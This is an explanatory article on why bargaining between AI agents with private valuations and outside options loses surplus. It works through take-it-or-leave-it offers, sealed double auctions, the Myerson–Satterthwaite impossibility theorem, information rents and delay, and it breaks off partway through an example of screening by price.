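# Bargaining inefficiency among AI agents with hidden valuations and outside options

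## What counts as a failed or wasteful bargain?

Bargaining is inefficient when two parties could both gain from a deal but part of that gain is wasted. They may never agree, agree late, settle for a worse deal than they could have had, or spend the gain on fighting over it. Economists have long studied this problem in wage talks and lawsuits, and it now also arises between computer programs that negotiate for people and firms. Unions strike and litigants fight on even when both sides would do better to settle on the same terms at the start. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) surveys work that attributes this to private information. Each side knows something about its own position that the other needs to know, and each has a reason to misstate it. Bargaining can therefore be inefficient even when both sides reason perfectly well, as most of the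 theory assumes they do.

### A seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.6

In a simple example, a seller and a buyer bargain over one item, each through a software agent, with money measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving up the item costs the seller 0.4, and owning it is worth 0.6 to the buyer. These amounts are the parties' valuations, and neither agent knows the other party's valuation.

Any price between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off. Together they gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is called the surplus, or the gains from trade. The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* page on the 2007 economics prize describes the same set-up, in which Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy.

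A party's type is everything it knows privately that affects the bargain. Here the type is a single number, though a type can also include a rival offer or an urgent deadline. The seller's agent does not know the buyer's type, but it has a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the buyer's possible types before bargaining starts. Suppose each agent thinks the other's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

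The agents also need a mechanism, which is a set of rules that turns their messages into payments and a decision on whether to trade. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes his version as a communication system with a rule, set in advance, that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In one mechanism, the seller names a single price, which the buyer can accept or reject. In another, both sides write down a price at the same time and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher.

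### What the alternative does to the price

A party that walks away usually gets something, called its outside option, which the examples so far have set to zero. Suppose the buyer could gain 0.1 by buying a substitute elsewhere. Buying here at price p gains it 0.6 − p, which is at least 0.1 only if p is no higher than 0.5. That makes 0.5 the buyer's reservation price, the worst price it would accept given its valuation and its outside option. Hwang and Li (2013), in *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option*, use the same subtraction for a buyer whose alternative has not arrived yet, taking the buyer's valuation minus what it expects to get by waiting for the alternative. A seller's outside option raises its reservation price. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 who could make a profit of 0.05 from another customer will not accept less than 0.45.

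Strictly, surplus is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. Once the buyer has its alternative, worth 0.1, and the seller has none, the surplus falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The item is worth as much as before, but surplus counts only what the deal adds to the 0.1 the buyer could get anyway. If the alternative were worth 0.3, the buyer would pay at most 0.3 and the seller would want at least 0.4, so the efficient outcome would be no deal. A failed negotiation therefore does not prove inefficiency.

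A seller cannot distinguish a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 and an alternative worth 0.1 from a buyer with a valuation of 0.5 and no alternative, because the seller sees only willingness to pay, which is 0.5 for both. *Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Costly Participation* (2021) derives this for a buyer who can still take the alternative after failing to get the item. A buyer can also invent an alternative, so a seller who cannot check the claim may ignore it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) starts from this difficulty. From here on, both parties in the running case have an outside option of zero unless stated otherwise.

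### How much, and for whom

At a price of 0.5, the seller and the buyer each gain 0.1. At 0.55, the seller gains 0.15 and the buyer gains 0.05. Both prices are equally efficient because the total gain is 0.2 either way, and efficiency depends on how much of the surplus the parties realise, regardless of how they divide it.

Researchers who test bargaining programs measure division and efficiency separately. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measure division by the surplus share (a buyer who pays 0.55 in the running example has a share of a quarter) and efficiency by the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The deal rate is a good measure of efficiency when a single item changes hands and delay doesn't reduce the surplus. In the experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), for instance,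 any deal realises the whole surplus. When delay does reduce the surplus, or the parties must also agree on a quantity, losses can be large even with a deal rate of 100 per cent.

The price only moves money between buyer and seller, so a dispute over it can leave the total surplus intact when valuations are known. For example, a seller who can make one final offer, and who knows that the buyer values the good at 0.6, asks 0.59. The buyer accepts, so the outcome is efficient even though the surplus is split unevenly.

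If the buyer's valuation is hidden, then under the seller's prior the buyer will accept a price p with probability 1 − p. A sale at that price earns the seller p − 0.4.

| Asking price | Chance of a sale | Gain from a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The seller does best by asking 0.7. The buyer, whose reservation price is 0.6, declines, and they lose the 0.2 they could have gained by trading, even though neither made a mistake. Their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. With private information, a strategy must specify what a party would do for every type it might have had. Here, whatever its cost, the seller asks for the midpoint between that cost and 1, and the buyer accepts any price up to its reservation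 price. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a definition that goes back to John Harsanyi's work in 1967 and 1968.

*Popular information* uses Erika's piano to explain why the seller overasks. If Erika raises her price slightly above what the piano is worth to her, she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she earns more on the rest. For the same reason, a buyer who could name the price would set it below what the piano is worth to them. Each accepts some risk of no deal in return for a better price if they do trade, which Ausubel and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between the terms of trade and its probability.

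The buyer's agent could tell the seller that its valuation is 0.6, but the seller would have little reason to believe it, because a buyer at 0.9 would send the same message if it lowered the price. The problem is not specific to the single-price rule, because a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that no voluntary, self-financing mechanism can eliminate the inefficiency in a case like this one.

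### Five forms of loss

The refusal at 0.7 is a missed deal, and it costs the full 0.2.

Delay wastes less each time but can happen in bargains that end well. Suppose each extra round of offers makes a gain worth a tenth less to both sides. A gain of 0.2 from a deal reached in the third round, two rounds late, is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, a loss of 0.038. These losses can add up even when nearly every bargain ends in a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time but lost 21–34% of the attainable surplus to delay, at the paper's assumed discount rates.

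Distorted terms are harder to spot because the parties still sign a deal, and on time. Suppose the item is divisible, so that half the quantity has half the value and half the cost. A half order then creates a surplus of 0.1, where a full order would have created 0.2. The parties may still settle on the half order because the buyer's agent suspects that the seller's true cost is only 0.2. If the agent pays 0.4 for a full order to every seller that claims high costs, every seller will claim them. So it offers a choice between a full order for 0.3 and a half order for 0.2. A seller with a cost of 0.2 gains 0.1 either way and may as well fill the full order. A seller with a cost of 0.4 would lose money on the full order but break even on the half order, so it takes the half order, and 0.1 of surplus is lost to deter other sellers from overstating their costs. Reducing quality can serve the same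 purpose as reducing quantity. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* describes the same problem in regulating polluting firms, where those that claim high costs of cutting emissions have to be held to a low level of activity, or all firms would make the claim.

In costly conflict, the parties spend resources on the dispute. If each side spends 0.03 on lawyers before they settle, 0.06 of the 0.2 has gone to people outside the bargain. The spending may still be rational for each side, since a costly fight can provide evidence that talk cannot. A union that can afford a long strike can show this by striking, which a weaker union would find too expensive to copy. Strikes usually involve both conflict and delay.

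The last type is the false deal, an agreement that leaves at least one party worse off than no deal. If the buyer's valuation is changed to 0.3 and the two agents settle at 0.35, each loses 0.05. Another price would divide the loss differently, but the total would still be 0.1 because the item moves from a party that values it at 0.4 to one that values it at 0.3. A false deal can also occur where surplus exists. In the original case, a price of 0.65 leaves the buyer 0.05 worse off and the seller 0.25 better off. The agents still realize the full surplus of 0.2, so the harm comes entirely from how it is divided. Neither agreement is individually rational, the economists' term for a deal that leaves no party worse off than its outside option.

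Whether an experiment can detect the first kind of false deal depends on its design. Bergemann and colleagues drew their numbers so that about 35% of cases held no surplus, and in those cases the right move was to walk away. *Used Car Salesbots?* always sets the buyer's reservation price above the seller's, so walking away is always a loss. False deals are harder to identify outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office market in which the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. That was a false deal if the second board was worth less to him than its price, and the agent had no way to ask him whether it was.

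### When programs do the bargaining

An AI bargaining agent is a program with a goal, a limit and the power to bind its principal, the person or organisation it bargains for. Many are now language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, though older negotiating programs exchange only numbers.

A few lines of instructions can state an agent's goal and limit. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the seller's agent is told its private cost and that a sale at price p earns it p minus that cost. It may propose a price, accept the other side's standing offer, or reject, which ends the negotiation. The running case uses this setup with a cost of 0.4. In conversation, "how about 0.5?" might be an offer or just a way to gauge interest. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one, sending a message and quitting, so that only a formal offer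 could lead to a deal.

An AI agent's power to bind its principal comes partly from law. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a model law on automated contracting that states can adopt. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, and unless the parties agree otherwise, a system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, even when the outcome was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. In Ohio, a statute reproduced by the legal database Trellis allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of it. A principal may well have to pay, therefore, when its program agrees to too high a price.

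Firms already delegate this way. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. In the one run of *Project Deal* that counted, Anthropic let agents for 69 employees close 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human sign-off.

Several features of such agents, most obviously their speed, could increase or reduce the losses. If a round of offers takes seconds, the principal loses almost nothing from each round of delay, but agents may then go through many more rounds. A principal can also instruct its agent to be more or less patient than the actual losses from waiting would warrant.

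The two sides may also run the same model, as they did throughout two of the four *Project Deal* markets. Copies share their training and may predict each other easily. But neither has access to the private number in the other's instructions, and two equally stubborn copies could fail to agree. Bergemann and colleagues paired each model with itself partly to see whether such pairs would trade efficiently or deadlock.

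Unlike a human negotiator's thoughts, an AI agent's code and instructions are text that another program could in principle read. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that trusted hardware and cryptography may help parties make credible commitments. But instructions that prove an agent's honesty could also reveal the worst deal it would accept, and the other side would need assurance that the agent is actually running the code and instructions it was shown.

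Training also affects how agents bargain. Bergemann and colleagues attribute some failures of general-purpose models to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, and Liang and Xu found that models from different companies split the surplus differently under the same instructions. An agent trained to be agreeable may close a deal that a tougher agent would have lost by asking for 0.7, but it may also agree to a deal when the buyer's valuation is 0.3.

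## Why do two parties miss a deal that both would want, and could any rules prevent it?

The seller who asked 0.7 and lost a buyer whose value was 0.6 played as well as possible under the rule that the seller names a single price. A better rule might have saved the deal, but a rule that works for one pair of values may fail for another. Economists therefore compare rules by the average surplus each realises over all the types the parties might have had.

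The seller's cost, c, and the buyer's valuation, v, are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 (a uniform distribution), as before. They are also independent, so neither party can infer anything about the other's number from its own. If the parties traded whenever v exceeded c, they would trade half the time. Two random points between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the expected surplus would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the most any rule can achieve.

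### One offer, take it or leave it

A seller with cost c who charges price p has an expected gain of (1 − p)(p − c). This gain is zero at p = c and at p = 1 and peaks halfway between them, so the seller's best price is (1 + c)/2.

A seller that asks for the midpoint turns away the lower half of the buyers it could profitably have served. These buyers have the least to gain, so the share of surplus lost is smaller than the share of deals lost. A seller with cost c could create an expected surplus of (1 − c)²/2 by selling to every buyer above c. Asking for the midpoint reduces this by (1 − c)²/8, which is a quarter of the surplus at every cost. Averaged over all costs, the expected surplus falls from 1/6 to 1/8, so 75% of the maximum remains even though half of the worthwhile deals are lost.

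The seller expects 1/12 under this rule and the buyer 1/24. If the buyer makes the offer instead, these expected gains swap: a buyer at v offers v/2, and total surplus is again 1/8. The pair in the running example would still miss the deal, since a buyer at 0.6 offers 0.3 and a seller at 0.4 refuses. Both versions also require the party making the offer to stick to it. A seller refused at 0.7 has learned that the buyer is below 0.7 and would like to make another offer, but allowing that would change the game.

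### Two sealed offers

A more balanced rule improves on giving one side all the power over the price. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed one such rule in their 1983 paper, *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. Both sides write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Economists call this a double auction because both sides submit prices.

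This rule would be perfectly efficient if both sides made honest offers, but each can do better by exaggerating. Each side's offer affects the price, so the buyer bids less than the item is worth to it and the seller asks for more than the item is worth to it, for the same reason that Erika asks too much for her piano. How much each should exaggerate depends on how much the other does, and in equilibrium, each side's exaggeration is a best reply to the other's.

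To find it, suppose that the seller's ask rises in a straight line with its cost. From the buyer's side, the asks are then spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask A. A bid of b beats the asks between A and b, so its chance of success is proportional to b − A. The asks it beats average (A + b)/2, which makes the average price 3b/4 + A/4. The buyer's expected gain is therefore proportional to

(b − A) × (v − 3b/4 − A/4).

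This is zero at b = A and at b = (4v − A)/3, and it peaks midway, at b = 2v/3 + A/3. By the same argument, a seller's best ask is 2c/3 + H/3 when bids are spread evenly up to some highest bid H.

Only A and H remain. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no cost, so A = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer at 1, so H = 2/3 + A/3. Together these give A = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are

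ask = 1/4 + 2c/3, and bid = 1/12 + 2v/3.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. In the running case, the seller asks about 0.517 and the buyer bids about 0.483. The bid is 0.033 too low, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 0.2.

Across all types, a gap of at least 1/4 occurs with probability 9/32, and the average gap in those cases is 1/2. The expected surplus is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, which is 84.4% of the maximum. Sealed offers therefore recover somewhat more than a third of the surplus lost under the single offer. A seller would still prefer the less efficient rule, because its expected gain is 1/12 (0.083) from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer and half of 9/64 (0.070) from the double auction.

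### Other ways to play the same game

The 84.4% figure is for the straight-line strategies, and the rule does not force anyone to use them. Suppose both sides expect to trade at 0.5 or not at all. A seller with a cost below 0.5 asks 0.5, and any other seller asks 1. A buyer with a value above 0.5 bids 0.5, and any other buyer bids 0. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. For example, a seller who asks slightly more than 0.5 loses the sale.

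Under that convention, the pair in the running example trades at 0.5. But a seller at 0.1 and a buyer at 0.4 do not trade, although they would have with the straight-line strategies. The convention yields an average surplus of 1/8, the same as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The convention could also use another price x, which would yield x(1 − x)/2, so at x = 0.05 the parties realise about 14% of the available surplus. In the worst equilibrium, the parties never trade because the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, and each strategy is a best response to the other.

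Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1987), in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found a very large set of such equilibria for the uniform case, ranging "from second-best to worthless". They called this a strong indictment of equilibrium theory as it then stood, since a theory that allows nearly any outcome gives no reason to recommend the rule. In the published version, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), they were a little more hopeful, suggesting that the rule might still be useful if real bargainers kept to straight-line strategies. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people used roughly straight-line strategies and captured a large part of the surplus.

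Having several equilibria is a practical problem for two software agents, because each may play a sensible strategy from a different one. Suppose a seller that values the item at 0.4 uses the straight-line strategy and asks 0.517, while a buyer that values it at 0.9 follows the 0.5 convention and bids 0.5. They don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 0.5 that they would have gained if both had followed the same equilibrium, whichever of the two it was.

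### The theorem

A take-it-or-leave-it offer and a double auction are only two rules out of an unlimited number. The parties could haggle for a week, send each other messages, hire a go-between, or use a rule that nobody has thought of yet. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, dealt with all of them at once. Their result needs the following conditions:

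1. One seller owns one indivisible object, and there is one potential buyer.
2. Each party knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw. The two draws are independent, and both parties know the distributions.
3. Each valuation has a continuous, positive probability density throughout some interval, and the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Sometimes trade is worthwhile and sometimes it is not.
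4. Both parties are risk neutral, and each one's benefit is the value of the object to it plus or minus the money that changes hands.
5. The parties play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
6. Each party, once it knows its own valuation, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
7. No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism is ex post efficient. Whatever the rules, two agents who would both gain from a trade will sometimes fail to make one.

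Several of the conditions are needed for the result, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example for the third. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's valuation is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. The rule "trade at 2 if both agree" then achieves every worthwhile deal, because a deal is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the valuation is 3. The intervals overlap, but each side has only the two values at the ends of its interval, so neither has a nearby type to imitate. Spreading any positive density, however small, over the whole intervals brings the impossibility back.

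Before Myerson and Satterthwaite, William Vickrey had shown that no mechanism can be efficient without a subsidy if honesty must be each party's best choice whatever the others do. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be an equilibrium, and found efficient mechanisms that needed no subsidy. In these mechanisms, however, a party that already knows its valuation may expect to lose by taking part, so a seller who knows its cost is high would stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite added the sixth condition, that parties are free to stay away, and showed that no efficient mechanism could then meet all the conditions. Their condition is mild because it applies only to what a party expects on average over the other's types, so a rule can satisfy it and still leave a party with a loss in a particular deal.

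The fourth condition matters too. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if what they would pay depends strongly enough on their wealth.

### Why honesty costs money

To prove a result about every possible rule, Myerson and Satterthwaite first use the revelation principle, which says that any equilibrium outcome of a bargaining game can also be produced by a mechanism in which the parties report their valuations honestly. In this mechanism, a trusted coordinator privately asks each party for its valuation, works out what that party would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium. In the double auction, for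 example, the coordinator would collect c and v, order a trade if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and set the price at (v + c + 0.5)/3.

We therefore need to study only mechanisms in which honest reporting is a best choice. Let Q(v) be the probability that a buyer who reports v gets the item, averaged over the seller's possible costs, and let U(v) be the gain that a buyer with valuation v expects from reporting honestly.

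A buyer who values the item at 0.6 could report 0.5. It would get the item as often as a buyer at 0.5 does and pay the same, but the item is worth 0.1 more to it, so its expected gain would be U(0.5) + 0.1 × Q(0.5). Honesty is a best choice only if U(0.6) is at least that large. Likewise, a buyer at 0.5 must not gain by reporting 0.6, so U(0.5) must be at least U(0.6) − 0.1 × Q(0.6). Together, these conditions mean that U rises from 0.5 to 0.6 by at least 0.1 × Q(0.5) and at most 0.1 × Q(0.6).

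The same holds for any pair of valuations, however close together. It follows that Q never falls as v rises, and that U grows at the rate Q(v):

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt.

A buyer's expected gain therefore depends only on the constant U(0) and how often buyers with lower valuations trade. The integral is the buyer's information rent, the gain a mechanism must leave the buyer so that it has no reason to understate its valuation. Sellers also earn rents for not overstating their costs. As a seller's cost rises towards 1, its expected gain falls at a rate equal to its probability of trading.

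Under full efficiency, a buyer with valuation v trades with every seller whose cost is below v. This happens with probability v, so Q(v) = v and the buyer's rent is v²/2. For a buyer with valuation 0.6, the rent is 0.18. That buyer meets a seller whose cost is below 0.6 with probability 0.6, and the gap between valuation and cost then averages 0.3. The expected surplus is therefore also 0.18, and the buyer must receive all of it.

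The seller must also expect to receive the whole surplus its trades create. A seller with a valuation of 0.4 meets a buyer with a higher valuation with probability 0.6, and the gap between them then averages 0.3, so the seller's rent is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Averaged over all types, buyers and sellers must each expect at least 1/6, for a total of 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6. No price can close the shortfall of 1/6, because a price only moves money from one party to the other. Full efficiency is therefore impossible in the uniform case without money from an outsider.

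An outsider with enough money could prevent missed deals by charging the buyer the seller's reported c and paying the seller the buyer's reported v. Neither party's report would then affect their own price, so both could safely be honest. In the running example, the buyer would pay 0.4, the seller would receive 0.6, and the outsider would lose 0.2.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest sufficient subsidy as a single integral. They multiply the chance that the seller's cost is below t by the chance that the buyer's valuation is above t, and integrate over every amount t in the overlap of the two intervals. With uniform types, this is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6 as before. The result is positive whenever the intervals overlap, so the theorem does not depend on the uniform assumption. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price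 Mechanisms*, uses the same product to calculate the surplus available under full information. The required subsidy therefore equals the entire surplus that trade would create when both valuations range over the same interval.

### Counting the cost of each trade

Full efficiency is impossible, but working out how each trade affects the budget helps show how much surplus the parties can achieve.

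Suppose a mechanism lets buyers at v trade slightly more often. They can pay up to v for the additional trades. But buyers above v, a fraction 1 − v of the total, now have more to gain from pretending to be at v, so their rents go up. The additional trade therefore brings in a net v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, which economists call the buyer's virtual valuation. On the seller's side, more trade at cost c raises the rents of all sellers with lower costs, a fraction c, so the trade costs c + c = 2c, which is called the virtual cost.

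Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, point out that these quantities are familiar from the textbook theory of monopoly. A shop that wants to sell one more unit has to cut its price to all its customers, so its marginal revenue is less than the price the last customer pays. Here, 2v − 1 is marginal revenue, and 2c is the marginal cost for a buyer who has to pay all its suppliers more to attract one more.

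A mechanism can run without outside money and leave no type worse off for taking part only if 2v − 1 − 2c averages at least zero over the trades it carries out. For the running pair, this figure is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Their trade would add 0.2 to the surplus, but other trades would have to offset the 0.6 shortfall.

Because 2v − 1 − 2c equals 2(v − c) − 1, the condition means that the average gap between valuation and cost, among the deals that go through, must be at least 1/2. Myerson and Satterthwaite stress that this holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", as long as either party is free to stay away. Efficient trade fails the condition because it includes so many deals with small gaps that the average would be only 1/3.

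| Rule and way of playing | Chance of trade | Average gap when they trade | Expected surplus | Share of maximum | Do 0.4 and 0.6 trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (impossible) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 100% | Yes |
| Seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% | No |
| Sealed offers, 0.5 convention | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% | Yes |
| Sealed offers, straight-line strategies | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 | 84.4% | No |

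### Why nothing beats 84.4%

The last three rows have an average gap of exactly 1/2, so each uses its full budget. They differ in which deals they use it on.

A deal with a gap above 1/2 relaxes the budget condition, so any good mechanism should include all such deals. A deal with a gap below 1/2 uses up some of the slack, and the smaller its gap, the more slack it uses and the less surplus it adds. For example, a gap of 0.4 adds 0.4 of surplus and lowers the slack by 0.1, while a gap of 0.2 adds 0.2 and lowers the slack by 0.3. The best policy is therefore to include deals from the largest gap downwards until the average gap of the included deals has fallen to 1/2.

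If the parties trade whenever the gap is at least g, the average gap among their trades is g + (1 − g)/3. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4. The second-best rule is to trade if and only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which means that no incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced mechanism can realise larger average gains.

The straight-line strategies do exactly this. They also give no gain to the types least keen to trade, a buyer at 0 and a seller at 1, who never trade. So a simple rule that people can carry out with two slips of paper does as well as any mechanism can, at least when the parties use these strategies. Even under the best rules available, the pair in the running example misses its deal because its surplus is small.

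The double auction matches the second-best in the uniform case, but not in general. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) let the price fall at any fixed point between the ask and the bid. They proved that for almost all other beliefs, the equilibria they studied fall short of the second-best.

The 84.4% figure is not typical of the second-best. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second-best realises at least half of the full surplus for any independent distributions, and that no higher figure holds in general. The worst case had been an open question for decades, and the best earlier bounds placed it between 31.7% and 73.6%. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) shows that a much cruder rule, letting a randomly chosen party make a take-it-or-leave-it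 offer, guarantees at least 1/3.147 of the full surplus, or about 32%, in every equilibrium.

The examples Liu and colleagues construct to push the second-best down towards one half are rather extreme. The seller's cost is nearly always close to the top of the range and the buyer's valuation close to the bottom, so there is seldom a deal to be made. Private information destroys the largest share of the surplus where there is little surplus to begin with, a tendency McAfee had noticed in 2007 in calculations with another family of distributions. This is more reassuring for a firm whose suppliers can nearly always serve it at a profit than for one that trades at thin margins.

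### What the theorem leaves open

If both parties can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, the theorem does not apply. Suppose everyone knows that the seller's cost is at most 0.4 and the buyer's valuation is at least 0.6. Both then gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5, whatever their exact values, and neither can gain by misreporting, because reports do not affect the price.

Efficient rules exist in that case, but the parties may not use them. Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. At a price of 0.6, the seller always makes the sale and gains 0.2. At 0.7, it sells three times in four and gains 0.3 each time, for an average of 0.225. So it asks 0.7, and a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 walks away from a deal that both knew to be worthwhile. Loertscher and Marx show that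 when the two ranges are separate but close together, bargaining is efficient only if neither side has much more bargaining power than the other. Who sets the terms affects efficiency unless the gap between the ranges is wide enough. Some of the inefficiency that people attribute to private information therefore comes from one side using its power over the price.

The theorem also applies only to equilibrium behavior. If the agents in the double auction reported their true values, the seller at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6 would trade at 0.5, and they would also trade in every other case where the buyer's value exceeded the seller's. Each would gain 1/12 on average. The theorem does not rule this out, and an agent trained to be candid might well report truthfully.

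Such honesty is easy to exploit, however. A buyer who knows that the seller's asks are honest does best to bid two thirds of its valuation. This raises the buyer's expected gain from 1/12 to 1/9 and lowers the seller's from 1/12 to 1/27. The total is 4/27, or 89% of the maximum, which is more than the second-best. The two parties together therefore gain more when one is honest than when neither is, but the honest one gains less. A principal whose agent kept losing in this way would presumably replace it or change its instructions, and with two such principals, bargaining would drift back towards the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

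The result concerns averages over types, so it does not imply that any particular pair must fail to trade. A fixed price of 0.5 lets the pair with values 0.4 and 0.6 trade, and some fixed price would do the same for any other pair with surplus between them. But someone would have to know both values already to pick the right price each time. The success or failure of a single negotiation is therefore no evidence of whether the parties chose good rules.

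### Smarter agents and faster agents

The proof gives no reason to expect that sufficiently capable agents would avoid these lost deals, because the parties in it already calculate perfectly and know the distributions exactly. A more intelligent buyer's agent sees more clearly that it gains by shading its bid. Both the shading and the lost deals come from what the parties want and what they know, which more computing power does not change.

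A 1993 market experiment hints at the same conclusion. As Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, programs that bid at random, barred only from making a loss, realised almost as much of the surplus as human traders did. The programs traded in a larger market, where the two-party theorem is less restrictive, but the result suggests that the rules and the number of traders matter more than how clever each trader is. Aldridge concludes that "impossibility results persist; only their cost moves" as the technology changes from floor trading to AI agents.

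Intelligence could help an agent guess the other side's number. An agent that has studied a thousand similar sales may know that both numbers lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected loss is then much smaller in money but the same as a proportion of the surplus, because this is the original problem at a fifth of the scale. The best possible rule still realises 84.4% of the surplus. That proportion improves only when guesses become good enough to separate the two ranges, or when an agent can prove its number to the other side, so that it is no longer private. But the other party has a strong incentive to make its number harder to guess. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as systems become more capable, their incentives to keep information private will probably limit what they tell each other more than any difficulty in communicating it.

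Bargaining faster does not get around the limit either. Two agents can exchange ten thousand offers in the time a person needs to read one, but the revelation principle still applies to a game with ten thousand rounds, because the coordinator in the proof can reproduce its outcome from two reports. If delay reduces a deal's value, a deal that comes late enough to be worth a tenth less counts in the calculation as a deal with a nine-in-ten chance of happening, so the same limit applies. If delay does not reduce the value, a buyer at 0.9 will hold out for a low price as readily as a buyer at 0.6, and the seller learns nothing from the holdout. McAfee, describing work by Ausubel and Deneckere, notes that parties who can keep bargaining may all reach their worthwhile deals eventually. They still gain no surplus over the one-shot limit, because they lose through delay what they would have lost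 in missed deals.

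## Why does bargaining take time when delay costs both sides?

Two agents who will settle at 0.5 next week could settle at 0.5 today and avoid the cost of a week's delay. Theory predicts that they will settle immediately when each side knows everything about the other.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each has a discount factor of, say, 0.9, meaning that a gain keeps 90% of its value after a wait of one round. A player who refuses an offer can make the next one, so a proposer has to offer at least as much as the other player would get by refusing. If proposers keep a share x, refusing is worth 0.9x, so the most a proposer can keep is x = 1 − 0.9x, or about 52.6%. In the running example, the seller asks for 0.505. The buyer could refuse and offer 0.495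 a round later, but its gain would be the same after discounting, so it accepts at once.

Differences in patience change the price but cause no delay. With discount factors d₁ for the first proposer and d₂ for the other player, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If the other player's factor falls to 0.8, the first proposer's share rises to 71%, and the players still agree in the first round.

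However, the seller can name 0.505 only if it knows that the buyer's valuation is 0.6. If it doesn't, it can try to find out by making offers and seeing which ones the buyer refuses, which takes time.

### Selling to the impatient first

A buyer with more to gain from a deal loses more by waiting. A seller can therefore sort buyers by starting with a high price and lowering it later, so that buyers with high valuations pay more to avoid waiting. Economists call this screening.

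Suppose a seller has a cost of 0, which the buyer knows. The buyer's valuation is 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise. The seller can make two offers, one round apart, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. If the buyer refuses the second offer, the talks end.

The seller gains little by asking for a high price first and then dropping to 4. A buyer with a valuation of 10 that expects a price of 4 next round can gain 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 by waiting, so it will pay at most 4.6 now. The seller therefore earns 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 on average, compared with 4 from selling to everyone at once.

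The seller does better by asking for 10 twice. In the last round, asking for 10 is worthwhile if the buyer has the high valuation with probability at least 0.4, because 0.4 × 10 equals the 4 that the seller could have for certain. Whether a refusal leaves the probability that high depends on how many high-value buyers accept the first offer:

- If they all accepted, a refusal would reveal a buyer at 4, and the second price would be 4. A high-value buyer would then have done better to wait.
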